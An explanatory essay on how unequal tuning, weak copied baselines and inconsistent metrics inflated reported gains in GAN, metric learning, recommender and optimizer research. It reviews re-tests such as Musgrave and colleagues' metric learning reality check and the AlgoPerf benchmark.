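The new GAN will also come out ahead about 91% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. All 110 trials come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best, and 100 of them belong to the new GAN, which gives a probability of 100/110. The size of the false gain does depend on the shape. If every FID between 40 and 80 were equally likely, the expected best scores would be 43.6 with 10 trials and 40.4 with 100, a gap of only 3.2. When many settings score close to the best a method can reach, ten trials are usually enough to find one of them.

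Whether retraining with new seeds would expose the false gain depends on why the scores varied. If the variation came entirely from the hyperparameters, the team really has found better settings for its own method. It could retrain both winners 50 times and find the full gap of 9.7 points with a tiny p-value. If half of the variance came from seeds, some of the new GAN's success was luck, and the expected gap after retraining falls by half, to about 4.8 points. Bajgar and colleagues give the general rule for scores that follow a normal distribution. The expected later score of the selected model is

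μ + ρσ*c*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the later scores, *c*<sub>*n*</sub> is the number from the previous calculation (with a minus sign when lower is better), and ρ is the correlation between the score used for selection and the later one. In some of their own experiments ρ was almost zero, so extra trials brought almost no lasting advantage. When ρ is high, the false gain disappears only if someone gives the baseline 100 trials as well.

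### Budgets in language research

Dodge and colleagues found comparisons whose outcome depended on the tuning budget. They tuned two programs that sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials each, but a neural network overtook it with more. In another case, earlier researchers had recommended leaving a pretrained language component fixed instead of training it further on the new task. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a budget of between about 6 hours and a day, but further training was better at 10 days, and a simpler component beat both below 2 hours.

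A published score can depend on a large tuning budget that the paper doesn't report. Dodge and colleagues needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before their expected score for a well-known question-answering model matched the published one. The model's developers had not reported how they tuned it. Of 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials.

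Readers who know the tuning budgets can still draw some conclusions from an unequal comparison. If the method with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because more tuning could only have helped it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the win may be due to the method, the budget or both. Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee a fair comparison either, because researchers often choose better search ranges for methods they know well.

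### Larger networks and spectral normalization

Lucic and colleagues measured how much tuning can matter, but not how much tuning earlier teams had given their baselines, so their results do not establish that any particular published gain was false. They also used one fairly small architecture and low-resolution images, and warned that larger networks might show larger differences between methods. The best CIFAR-10 score in their table is 55.2, where lower is better, while real photographs from the same dataset score about 5 against each other. All seven GANs were still far from producing realistic images, and changes that hardly matter at that level of quality could matter a great deal to a stronger generator.

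Several of the same researchers tested this in a follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018). They used deeper networks on larger images of faces and on about three million pictures of bedrooms. For each method, they tried 24 settings from earlier papers, each with five seeds, and up to 240 more from an automated search that used earlier scores to choose new settings. This time they separately varied the loss function, the architecture and the techniques for keeping the discriminator stable.

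Spectral normalization helped most consistently. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) had proposed it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, and so limits how abruptly the discriminator's output can change. Kurach and colleagues reproduced the original results and found an improvement on both new datasets and with both architectures. Spectral normalization also needed little tuning. In one comparison, a gradient penalty needed at least six hyperparameter settings to bring FID below 100, and spectral normalization did better with two. The non-saturating loss again performed well, and the team recommended combining it with spectral normalization as the default for a new dataset.

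They also found that research groups calculated FID differently. Some compared generated images with training images and others with test images, and the number of images varied. These choices could change the score by more than 10%, so a researcher who copied a baseline's FID from an earlier paper could report a gain or a loss that came only from the difference in calculation.

### GAN changes that later proved useful

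Scale brought some of the largest gains. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN, which generates images for a requested category. They started from a published GAN with an FID of 18.65 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Using eight times as many images per training step, along with some adjusted training settings, lowered the FID to 12.39, and making the network 50% wider lowered it to 9.54. Three smaller design changes brought it to 8.51, though the last changed the score by less than the standard deviation between seeds. The later figures are averages over eight seeds, and the total improvement is many times the spread between them. The extra budget went into larger training runs, and a team with less hardware could not have closed the gap by trying more settings.

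Even a successful method can have a poorly tuned version in the literature. In *StudioGAN*, Kang, Shin and Park (2022) reimplemented about 30 GANs in one codebase. Their BigGAN reached an FID of 4.16 on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.73 in the original paper and 7.27 in a later one. They attribute the improvement to hyperparameters and implementation details but could not separate the causes. A new method with an FID of 7 would have halved BigGAN's original FID but still scored worse than their BigGAN. Their reimplementations sometimes scored worse than the originals. One GAN reached only 51.82 on ImageNet, where its developers had reported 18.28.

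Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) separated the contributions of the loss and the architecture in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. They stripped StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, of its special features and rebuilt it in steps, with networks of roughly equal size and mostly StyleGAN2's own training settings. After the same amount of training on photographs of faces, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52 and the stripped version 12.46. A new loss lowered this to 11.65, and modern network components lowered it to 7.05, so most of the recovery came from the architecture. The headline FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, is weaker evidence for the design because the team had tuned the training settings of its final model.

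The new loss contributed more than FID on faces shows. On a test with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, a GAN trained with the new loss generated all 1,000, while one trained with the classic GAN loss and the same two gradient penalties generated 693. With only one of the penalties, training failed under either loss. The new loss compares each generated image with a real one instead of judging it alone, an idea from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). That paper tested the idea with a single seed because of limited computing power, and encouraged researchers with more computing power to experiment further.

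## Unequal comparisons in deep metric learning

Suppose an online shop wants customers to search its catalog with a photograph. The program has to find pictures of the same product, even if the shop added it after training ended, so it cannot rely on a fixed list of categories. One solution is metric learning, in which researchers train a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 numbers that gives the position of a point. Training moves the points for images of the same thing close together and the points for images of different things far apart. The program then returns the catalog images whose points are nearest to the point for the customer's photograph.

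Researchers usually test such networks on three datasets: CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species), Cars196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (about 120,000 photographs of 22,634 products). They train on half of the classes and test on the other half. The usual score is Recall@1, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same class.

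Many papers in the field propose a new loss function, and most compare it with two losses from 2006. The contrastive loss works on pairs of images:

*L* = [*d*<sub>p</sub> − *m*<sub>pos</sub>]<sub>+</sub> + [*m*<sub>neg</sub> − *d*<sub>n</sub>]<sub>+</sub>.

Here *d*<sub>p</sub> is the distance between two images of the same class, *d*<sub>n</sub> is the distance between two images of different classes, and [*x*]<sub>+</sub> equals *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The network pays a penalty when a matching pair is farther apart than *m*<sub>pos</sub> or a non-matching pair is closer than *m*<sub>neg</sub>. The triplet loss only requires that an image lie closer to a matching image than to a non-matching one, by a margin *m*:

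*L* = [*d*<sub>ap</sub> − *d*<sub>an</sub> + *m*]<sub>+</sub>.

By 2019, many papers reported accuracy more than double that of the contrastive loss and nearly 50% higher than that of the triplet loss. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested these gains in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* and concluded that the true improvement had been marginal.

### Several changes at once

The main problem in the GAN comparisons was unequal tuning. Metric learning papers often changed the network, embedding size and image processing along with the loss, so readers could not tell which change had raised the score.

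The choice of network matters because researchers start from one already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Musgrave and colleagues measured the Recall@1 of three such networks on CUB200 before any metric learning. GoogLeNet scored 41.1, ResNet50 48.7 and BN-Inception 51.1. Larger embeddings also tend to raise accuracy. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019) lists the settings behind 12 published methods, which between them used three different networks and embedding sizes from 64 to 1,024.

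Some differences did not appear in the papers. Most papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but the published code for some recent ones used a more elaborate method that helps prevent overfitting. The code for one 2019 paper froze certain network parameters, a step the paper did not mention. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on CUB200. Most papers also gave no confidence intervals, although many of the gains they claimed were only a few points.

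### The margin loss and its stronger network

Musgrave and colleagues single out a widely cited 2017 paper that used ResNet50 while its competitors used GoogLeNet. They do not name it, but the description fits *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, by Wu, Manmatha and colleagues. Wu and colleagues proposed a "margin loss", which learns the boundary between matching and non-matching pairs, and distance-weighted sampling, which picks non-matching images evenly across the range of distances. Their method scored 63.6 on CUB200, compared with 42.6 for the triplet loss in the same table.

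Later teams tested both losses on equal terms, among them Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*. These are the Recall@1 scores on CUB200:

| Source | Network | Margin loss | Triplet loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet50 for margin, GoogLeNet for triplet | 63.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Fehérvári and colleagues | BN-Inception for both | 51.3 | 50.9 | 0.4 |
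| Fehérvári and colleagues | ResNet50 for both | 59.6 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Roth and colleagues | ResNet50 for both, older sampling for triplet | 63.1 | 60.1 | 3.0 |
| Roth and colleagues | ResNet50 for both, distance-weighted sampling for both | 63.1 | 62.9 | 0.2 |
| Musgrave and colleagues | BN-Inception for both | 54.8 | 55.8 | −1.0 |

Most of the 21-point gap came from something other than the loss. ResNet50's lead over GoogLeNet, 7.6 points in Musgrave and colleagues' measurements, would explain about a third of it. That figure is rough, because Roth and colleagues shortened the networks' outputs in a different way and found GoogLeNet slightly ahead on the same bird dataset. The effect of a network also depends on the loss. In Fehérvári and colleagues' tests, moving from BN-Inception to ResNet50 raised the score with the margin loss by 8.3 points and lowered the score with the triplet loss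 by 2.7, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for the better network. Their low triplet score with ResNet50 probably comes from their set-up, since Roth and colleagues got 60.1 from the same loss and network with a larger embedding.

Wu and colleagues' other claim, that the choice of training examples matters as much as the loss, held up well. When Roth and colleagues trained models with the triplet loss on SOP, the scores were 67.9 with random examples, 73.6 with the older sampling method and 77.4 with distance-weighted sampling.

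### Copied baselines, accuracy measures and validation sets

The two classic losses also looked bad because few researchers had implemented them well. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores to a 2016 paper, whose code used only *N*/2 pairs or *N*/3 triplets from a batch of *N* images. With a batch of 32 images, it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. In most later papers, researchers cited the low scores instead of running the baselines themselves.

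Recall@1 hides large differences between embeddings. Suppose that a bird photograph has ten matching images in the test set. One program ranks all ten at the top, and another ranks a single match first and then nine wrong images. Both earn 100%. Musgrave and colleagues propose MAP@R instead:

MAP@R = (1/*R*) Σ<sub>*i*=1..*R*</sub> *P*(*i*).

*R* is the number of matching images, and *P*(*i*) is the share of the first *i* results that are correct if the *i*-th result is itself correct, and 0 otherwise. The first program scores 100% and the second 10%. Another popular measure, normalized mutual information, rises with the number of classes regardless of what the network has learned. On this measure, a GoogLeNet with random weights scored 23.6 on CUB200 and 81.2 on SOP.

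Most papers also had no validation set. The researchers measured test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value, so the published scores partly reflected luck and fitting to the test set.

### Fourteen methods under one protocol

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 loss functions, plus one of them combined with a method for choosing training pairs. All 14 setups used BN-Inception, 128-dimensional embeddings, and the same cropping and optimizer.

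For each method they ran 50 rounds of an automated search over the loss's hyperparameters. Each round split the training classes into four groups, trained on three and validated on the fourth, in every combination. The validation classes were therefore new to the network, as the test classes would be. With the best settings, they trained four models, joined their embeddings into one of 512 numbers, and measured the test accuracy. They repeated this final training ten times and reported 95% confidence intervals. These are the Recall@1 scores for ten of the methods:

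| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained network only) | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| Normalized softmax | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.2 | 75.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
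| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive loss from 2006 had the highest score of all 14 methods on CUB200. The best newer losses beat it by a relative 4.6% on Cars196 and 4.2% on SOP, where papers had claimed gains of more than 100%.

Newer losses did bring some progress. On Cars196, CosFace made a fifth fewer errors than the contrastive loss. Random variation between runs cannot explain leads of three to four points, because most confidence intervals extend half a point or less on each side. CosFace and ArcFace were developed for face verification, and metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons, although they are not specific to faces.

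Identical settings can also put some methods at a disadvantage. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 images, and FastAP was among the weakest methods. When they repeated the CUB200 tests with batches of 256, it caught up with the others.

### Agreement and disagreement among the re-tests

Roth and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, ran each method five times with ResNet50 and also found that the losses performed much more similarly than the literature suggested. On CUB200 most scored between 59.6 and 63.1, and the contrastive loss scored 61.5. They tuned each loss only with a small search around its published settings, and Musgrave and colleagues criticize them for not addressing feedback from the test set.

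Fehérvári and colleagues had also found that several older methods did much better than their published scores, but their results still showed wide gaps between methods. On Cars196 the normalized softmax loss scored 77.0 and the triplet loss 60.9, and they called further comparisons with this version of the triplet loss obsolete. In Musgrave and colleagues' tests, the same two losses were only four points apart. The earlier comparison was not entirely equal, because the softmax embeddings had 2,048 binary values while most of the others had 64 floating-point numbers, although both take up the same storage. The choice of triplets probably mattered too. In Roth and colleagues' tests on Cars196, the triplet loss trailed softmax by six points with the older sampling method and matched it with distance-weighted sampling.

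Roth and colleagues also found that networks tended to do worse on new classes when they squeezed the training images into fewer directions of the embedding space. To counter this, they occasionally swapped the matching and the non-matching image during training, which pushes images of the same class slightly apart. With everything else unchanged, this raised the score on Cars196 from 75.8 to 81.1 for the contrastive loss and from 79.1 to 81.2 for the triplet loss. They claim a boost on all three datasets, but the reported changes on SOP were 0.2 points or less.

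### Later papers on metric learning

Some later papers adopted parts of the new protocol. *Deep Metric Learning with Chance Constraints* (2022) re-ran every competing method in one framework. It took the hyperparameters from an earlier automated search, apparently Musgrave and colleagues', and did not further tune the loss settings for its own method, which favors the baselines. *Generalized Sum Pooling for Metric Learning* (2023) includes a "fair evaluation" with four models per method alongside a "conventional" one.

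*Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) gave each loss 50 search rounds and ten final runs, and reported confidence intervals. This comparison is in an appendix and covers only a selection of losses, and the paper notes that a full reality check would cover all the recent ones. All three papers propose new methods, and they are too few to show how common equal comparisons have become.

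### Neural recommendation

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, had a similar problem with baselines. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, each proposing a deep learning method for listing the items a user is most likely to want. They counted a paper as reproducible if working code and at least one of its datasets were available, and waited 30 days for replies to their requests. Only 7 of the 18 met this standard. The other 11 may have reported real gains, but outsiders had no practical way to confirm them.

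The team ran the seven neural methods with their original code, published settings and original evaluation procedure, and compared them with simple baselines. Some baselines recommend items that similar users chose, and one recommends the most popular items to everybody. The team tried 35 settings for each baseline that had settings to tune. Six of the seven neural methods failed to beat the baselines consistently. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat them by 10 to 20%, but its advantage over SLIM, a linear method from 2011, depended on the measure. On Netflix data, Mult-VAE found slightly more of the relevant items than SLIM, but the two were nearly equal on a measure that also rewards ranking relevant items near the top.

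The SpectralCF method's lead came from an unusual test set. On the split of the MovieLens film data that its developers shared, it found 50% more of the relevant films than the best baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that this test set contained far more ratings of popular films than a random split would. When they split the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the relevant films with 20 recommendations. The best simple baseline found 29.1%, and recommending the most popular films to everyone found 18.5%.

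Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper, as the low triplet scores had. Several researchers used neural collaborative filtering, a 2017 method, as their baseline. In the re-test, simple baselines outperformed it on one dataset and SLIM did so on the other, so a new neural method could improve on it and still be worse than an older, simpler one. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study to 12 reproducible neural methods and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them.

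## Comparing optimizers fairly

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, measures the loss, and calculates the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The optimizer turns the gradient *g* into a change in the weights θ. The oldest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every weight against its gradient, in proportion to the learning rate η:

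θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η*g*.

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous change, so that steps in a consistent direction build up. Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and a running average *v* of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η*m*/(√*v* + ε).

This division lets a weight with small gradients move about as far as a weight with large ones. The number ε, usually 10<sup>−8</sup>, prevents division by zero. AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), became the standard optimizer for language models.

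A faster optimizer would save a lot of money. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from general text, accounted for over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3. On a $10 million run, an optimizer that needs half the computation saves $5 million, and one that is 1.1 times as fast saves about $0.9 million. The paper lists ten recent optimizers with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. It found that developers of large models had adopted hardly any of them, even though researchers should be able to prove a speedup easily by keeping the network and data the same and comparing one number.

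### Optimizers that contain other optimizers

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that some optimizers are special cases of others. Momentum becomes SGD when it carries over none of the previous update, and Adam can approximate momentum arbitrarily closely if ε is large enough.

If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01, and we ignore the averaging, then *m* is the gradient and √*v* is its size. With ε = 10<sup>−8</sup>, Adam moves both weights by the full learning rate, because 1/1 and 0.01/0.01 are both 1. With ε = 1,000, the ratios are about 0.001 and 0.00001. If the learning rate is also multiplied by 1,000, Adam moves the weights by about 1 and 0.01 times the original learning rate, almost exactly as SGD would.

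Choi and colleagues write this relationship as SGD ⊆ momentum ⊆ Adam. With unlimited tuning, Adam can't do worse than momentum, and momentum can't do worse than SGD, because the search would eventually reach settings that imitate the simpler method. If a paper reports SGD beating Adam, then Adam wasn't fully tuned. This might not have mattered in practice if the necessary settings had been too hard to find.

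Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam reached worse validation accuracy than SGD on every task they tried, after tuning only the learning rate and its decay schedule. Choi and colleagues re-ran one of these experiments, an image network on CIFAR-10, with the original code. Adam again did worse when they tuned only the initial learning rate, but when they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers in the comparison reached nearly the same test error.

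The other ranking came from Schneider and colleagues (2019), who had also tuned only the learning rate. Momentum beat Adam on an image task, and plain SGD slightly beat both at predicting the text of *War and Peace*. Once Choi and colleagues tuned all the hyperparameters, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD on both tasks, so the search ranges had determined the winner.

Most papers had left ε at its default. Its best values spanned ten orders of magnitude across four of Choi and colleagues' tasks. NAdam, an Adam variant, trained a ResNet-50 to 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with ε = 9,475. The best published result with standard image processing was 76.5%.

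Giving every optimizer the same search range does not make a comparison fair, because a learning rate of 0.001 has different effects in different update formulas. Choi and colleagues chose a separate range for each optimizer after preliminary trials and revised the ranges that worked badly. They admit that the effort and experience behind such choices are hard to measure. Their argument also can't be used to rank two optimizers when neither is a special case of the other, such as Adam and NAdam. With few tuning trials, the extra hyperparameters of a more general optimizer can put it at a disadvantage.

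### Re-tests before 2024

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, listed more than a hundred optimizers and tested 15 popular ones on eight tasks. They gave each optimizer budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 tuning runs, combined each budget with four learning-rate schedules, and repeated the best setting with ten seeds. The benchmark took 53,760 training runs.

Schmidt and colleagues found that no optimizer won consistently and that newer methods did not beat Adam by a significant and consistent margin. Running several optimizers with default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning one of them. Retuning a single optimizer or rerunning it with new seeds changed scores about as much as switching optimizers did. They concluded that the field was "in danger of being drowned by noise".

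Their tasks were small, though. The longest took five and a half hours on an old graphics processor, and none involved ImageNet or a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Choi and colleagues had found that optimizers performed almost equally well on a small image network but very differently on a transformer. On the transformer, Adam reached a target error in 60% of the steps momentum needed, and matched SGD's final result in a quarter of the steps.

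Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested two new optimizers on transformers. Lion came from an automated search over possible update rules, and Sophia uses an estimate of how sharply the loss curves. Sophia's developers had claimed that it was twice as fast as AdamW. Kaddour and colleagues trained two older language models, BERT and T5, for exactly 6, 12 or 24 hours, tuned every method, and then measured performance on language tasks. These are the average scores after 24 hours, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

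| Optimizer | BERT on GLUE | BERT on SuperGLUE | T5 on instruction tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 39.5 ± 0.1 |
| Lion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 57.2 ± 2.3 | 33.7 ± 0.0 |
| Sophia | 72.3 ± 3.8 | 57.5 ± 0.7 | 34.1 ± 1.1 |

Neither Lion nor Sophia improved on AdamW. Sophia showed no speedup in BERT's validation loss, even when the researchers excluded the time it spends estimating curvature. Both may have scored low partly because earlier researchers had developed the training setup around AdamW. Both were also numerically unstable at first, and on T5 they needed a learning rate adjustment that AdamW also needs.

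Kaddour and colleagues also explained how an unfair comparison can produce an apparent speedup. Researchers usually lower the learning rate during training, and a network reaches its best performance only near the end of this schedule. Suppose a new method completes 100,000 steps in 20 hours and AdamW completes them in 24. If researchers compare the two after 20 hours, AdamW is only five sixths of the way through its schedule and looks worse than it is. With a schedule that ended at 20 hours, it might have matched the new method. Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in several of the papers they examined. They recommend fixing a time budget in advance, fitting each schedule to it, and comparing only the final models. To make times comparable between laboratories, they multiply the number of steps by the time one step takes on a reference machine.

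Wen and colleagues later found a less visible cause for Sophia's claimed gain, which was that its developers' program did not fully shuffle the training text. The developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but the incomplete shuffling made the best rate much lower than usual. With proper shuffling, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

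### The AlgoPerf competition

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), by a working group of the industry consortium MLCommons, argued that there had been little progress on optimizers because there was no convincing way to compare them. The paper introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark in which competitors submit only a training algorithm. The organizers supply the networks, data and machines, so a competitor cannot gain by changing the network.

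AlgoPerf measures how long each submission takes to reach a validation score that the organizers set for each task. A submission that doesn't reach the target within the task's time limit gets an infinite time. The final score depends on how often a submission reaches the target within 1.5 times, 2 times and so on of the fastest competitor's time, so it rewards reliability across tasks more than a few record times. The first competition had eight main tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and reconstruction of medical scans. The organizers discouraged overfitting by creating modified versions of some tasks after submissions closed.

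Competitors could enter under either of two tuning rules:

- **External tuning.** The competitor supplies one range of hyperparameters for all tasks. The organizers try five settings from it on each task and keep the fastest. They do this five times with different seeds and take the median.
- **Self-tuning.** The organizers run the algorithm without any outside tuning. If it searches for good settings during training, that time counts, but the time limit is three times as long.

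*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 18 submissions from ten teams. The winner under external tuning, Distributed Shampoo, was on average about 28% faster than a well-tuned NAdamW, a variant of AdamW. Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights during training, so it needs no planned learning-rate schedule.

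No submission reached the target on every task. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest submission. The average speedups are less reliable than the rankings, because Kasimbeg and colleagues recorded the time limit as the training time for runs that never reached the target. One submission that had a valid time on only four tasks came third in average speedup.

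The organizers had to remove differences between two software frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, that had nothing to do with optimizers. The frameworks start the weights at different random values by default. Their running times also differed by up to 60%, enough to hide the 28% gain, until the team adopted newer PyTorch features.

### Muon and the NanoGPT speed contest

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024, during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The contest started from Andrej Karpathy's program, which needed about 45 minutes to reach a loss of 3.28. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants cut this to three minutes by January 2025, and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a post by a contestant, describes a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6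 seconds faster than the one before.

Muon changes whole matrices of weights together, whereas AdamW scales each weight separately. A gradient matrix typically has a few dominant directions, and most of the update goes into them. Muon takes the momentum matrix *M* and replaces it with

*O* = *M*(*M*<sup>T</sup>*M*)<sup>−1/2</sup>,

which has the same directions but gives each of them the same strength. Computing *O* exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications. AdamW still handles the embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers, and other parameters that do not form suitable matrices.

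The contest rules in the *modded nanogpt* code repository require contestants to leave the data unchanged and to show that their average validation loss is at most 3.28, at a significance level of 0.01. This stops a contestant from submitting one lucky run. For example, if 25 runs averaged 3.279 with a standard deviation of 0.002, the p-value would be just under 0.01. At three minutes each, those runs would take only 75 minutes.

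A contest record is weak evidence for an optimizer, because contestants can change the network at the same time. The record of January 16, 2025, for instance, combined a new attention pattern, merged weight matrices, a smaller ε and a faster implementation of Muon, according to the repository's record table. Timing rules also affect the records. The next record lowered the time from 2.992 to 2.933 minutes, but the same program took 2.997 minutes under updated timing rules. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that such short runs may be weak evidence about longer ones.

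### Muon against a tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until no change helped. They also varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the Chinchilla rule of thumb, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

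To express a lower loss as a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer. If Muon reaches a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

They first showed how weak the usual baseline had been. Several papers with claims of a twofold speedup had used the AdamW settings from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. On a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast. Sharing settings between optimizers did not work either, since the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. The claims and the results of the re-test compare as follows:

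| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Speedup in Wen and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant on models under 0.5 billion parameters |
| Mars, Cautious AdamW | 2 | Under 1.2 on average |
| Soap | 1.4 | About 1.3 on smaller models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 on smaller models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |

Matrix methods such as Muon, Soap and Kron consistently did better than methods that treat each weight separately. Muon led with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. On the largest model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did not do better on ten standard language tests, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15.

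Wen and colleagues measure speedups in tokens rather than hours. They cite evidence that a good implementation keeps the extra time per step under 10%, but an overhead near 10% would cancel a speedup of 1.1.

Semenov and colleagues (2025) reached a different ranking, with Mars and another method, AdEMAMix, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favors methods that average the noise away. The two groups also searched different ranges of learning rates, which Choi and colleagues had warned can change the ranking.

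### Results from 2026

The 2026 edition of AlgoPerf included a language model for the first time and tested 13 self-tuning submissions on nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. Its developers had set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so the submission was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that actually used the slow average came twelfth.

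Muon came sixth, and its place depended on how much tuning the rules allowed. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four algorithms. They scored each algorithm by dividing the time limit by the time it took to reach the target and averaging over the tasks, using estimated times for some runs that missed the target. With the best setting for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With one setting for all tasks, NAdamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93. A team may therefore prefer Muon if it can tune for its own task and NAdamW if it wants a reliable default.

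*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW by both amount of data and training time, on two small language models and two image models, with the same starting weights for both optimizers. Muon reached a lower loss in every comparison with equal data. When compared by training time, Muon still led on images but AdamW led on language, because the standard Muon program spent over half of the training time on the optimizer itself. Muon was also riskier without tuning, since a randomly chosen setting was on average 13.7% worse than the best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

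Pretraining can affect which optimizer performs better in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to particular tasks. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports results for models with 1.2 billion parameters. In the tests with the most pretraining data, a model pretrained with AdamW scored 27.8% on school mathematics problems after fine-tuning with AdamW and 26.4% after fine-tuning with Muon, a difference within the variation between random seeds. A model pretrained with Muon scored 30.8% after fine-tuning with AdamW and 33.8% with Muon. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the amount of pretraining data can also reverse which optimizer performs better.

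### The cost of a reliable answer

The first AlgoPerf competition took 4,270 training runs and about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU machines, or roughly 45 years on a single GPU. Scoring one submission under external tuning took nearly five months of machine time. Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed dropping the modified tasks and running three repetitions instead of five. Running fewer repetitions would by itself cut computing by 40%. Even with both changes, few groups with a new optimizer could afford to run the benchmark.

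Wen and colleagues saved compute by fully tuning smaller models and fitting a formula that predicts the best hyperparameters for larger ones. They checked the formula against a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted hyperparameters gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They did not report the same check for Muon, so less accurate predictions may explain part of its smaller lead at that size.

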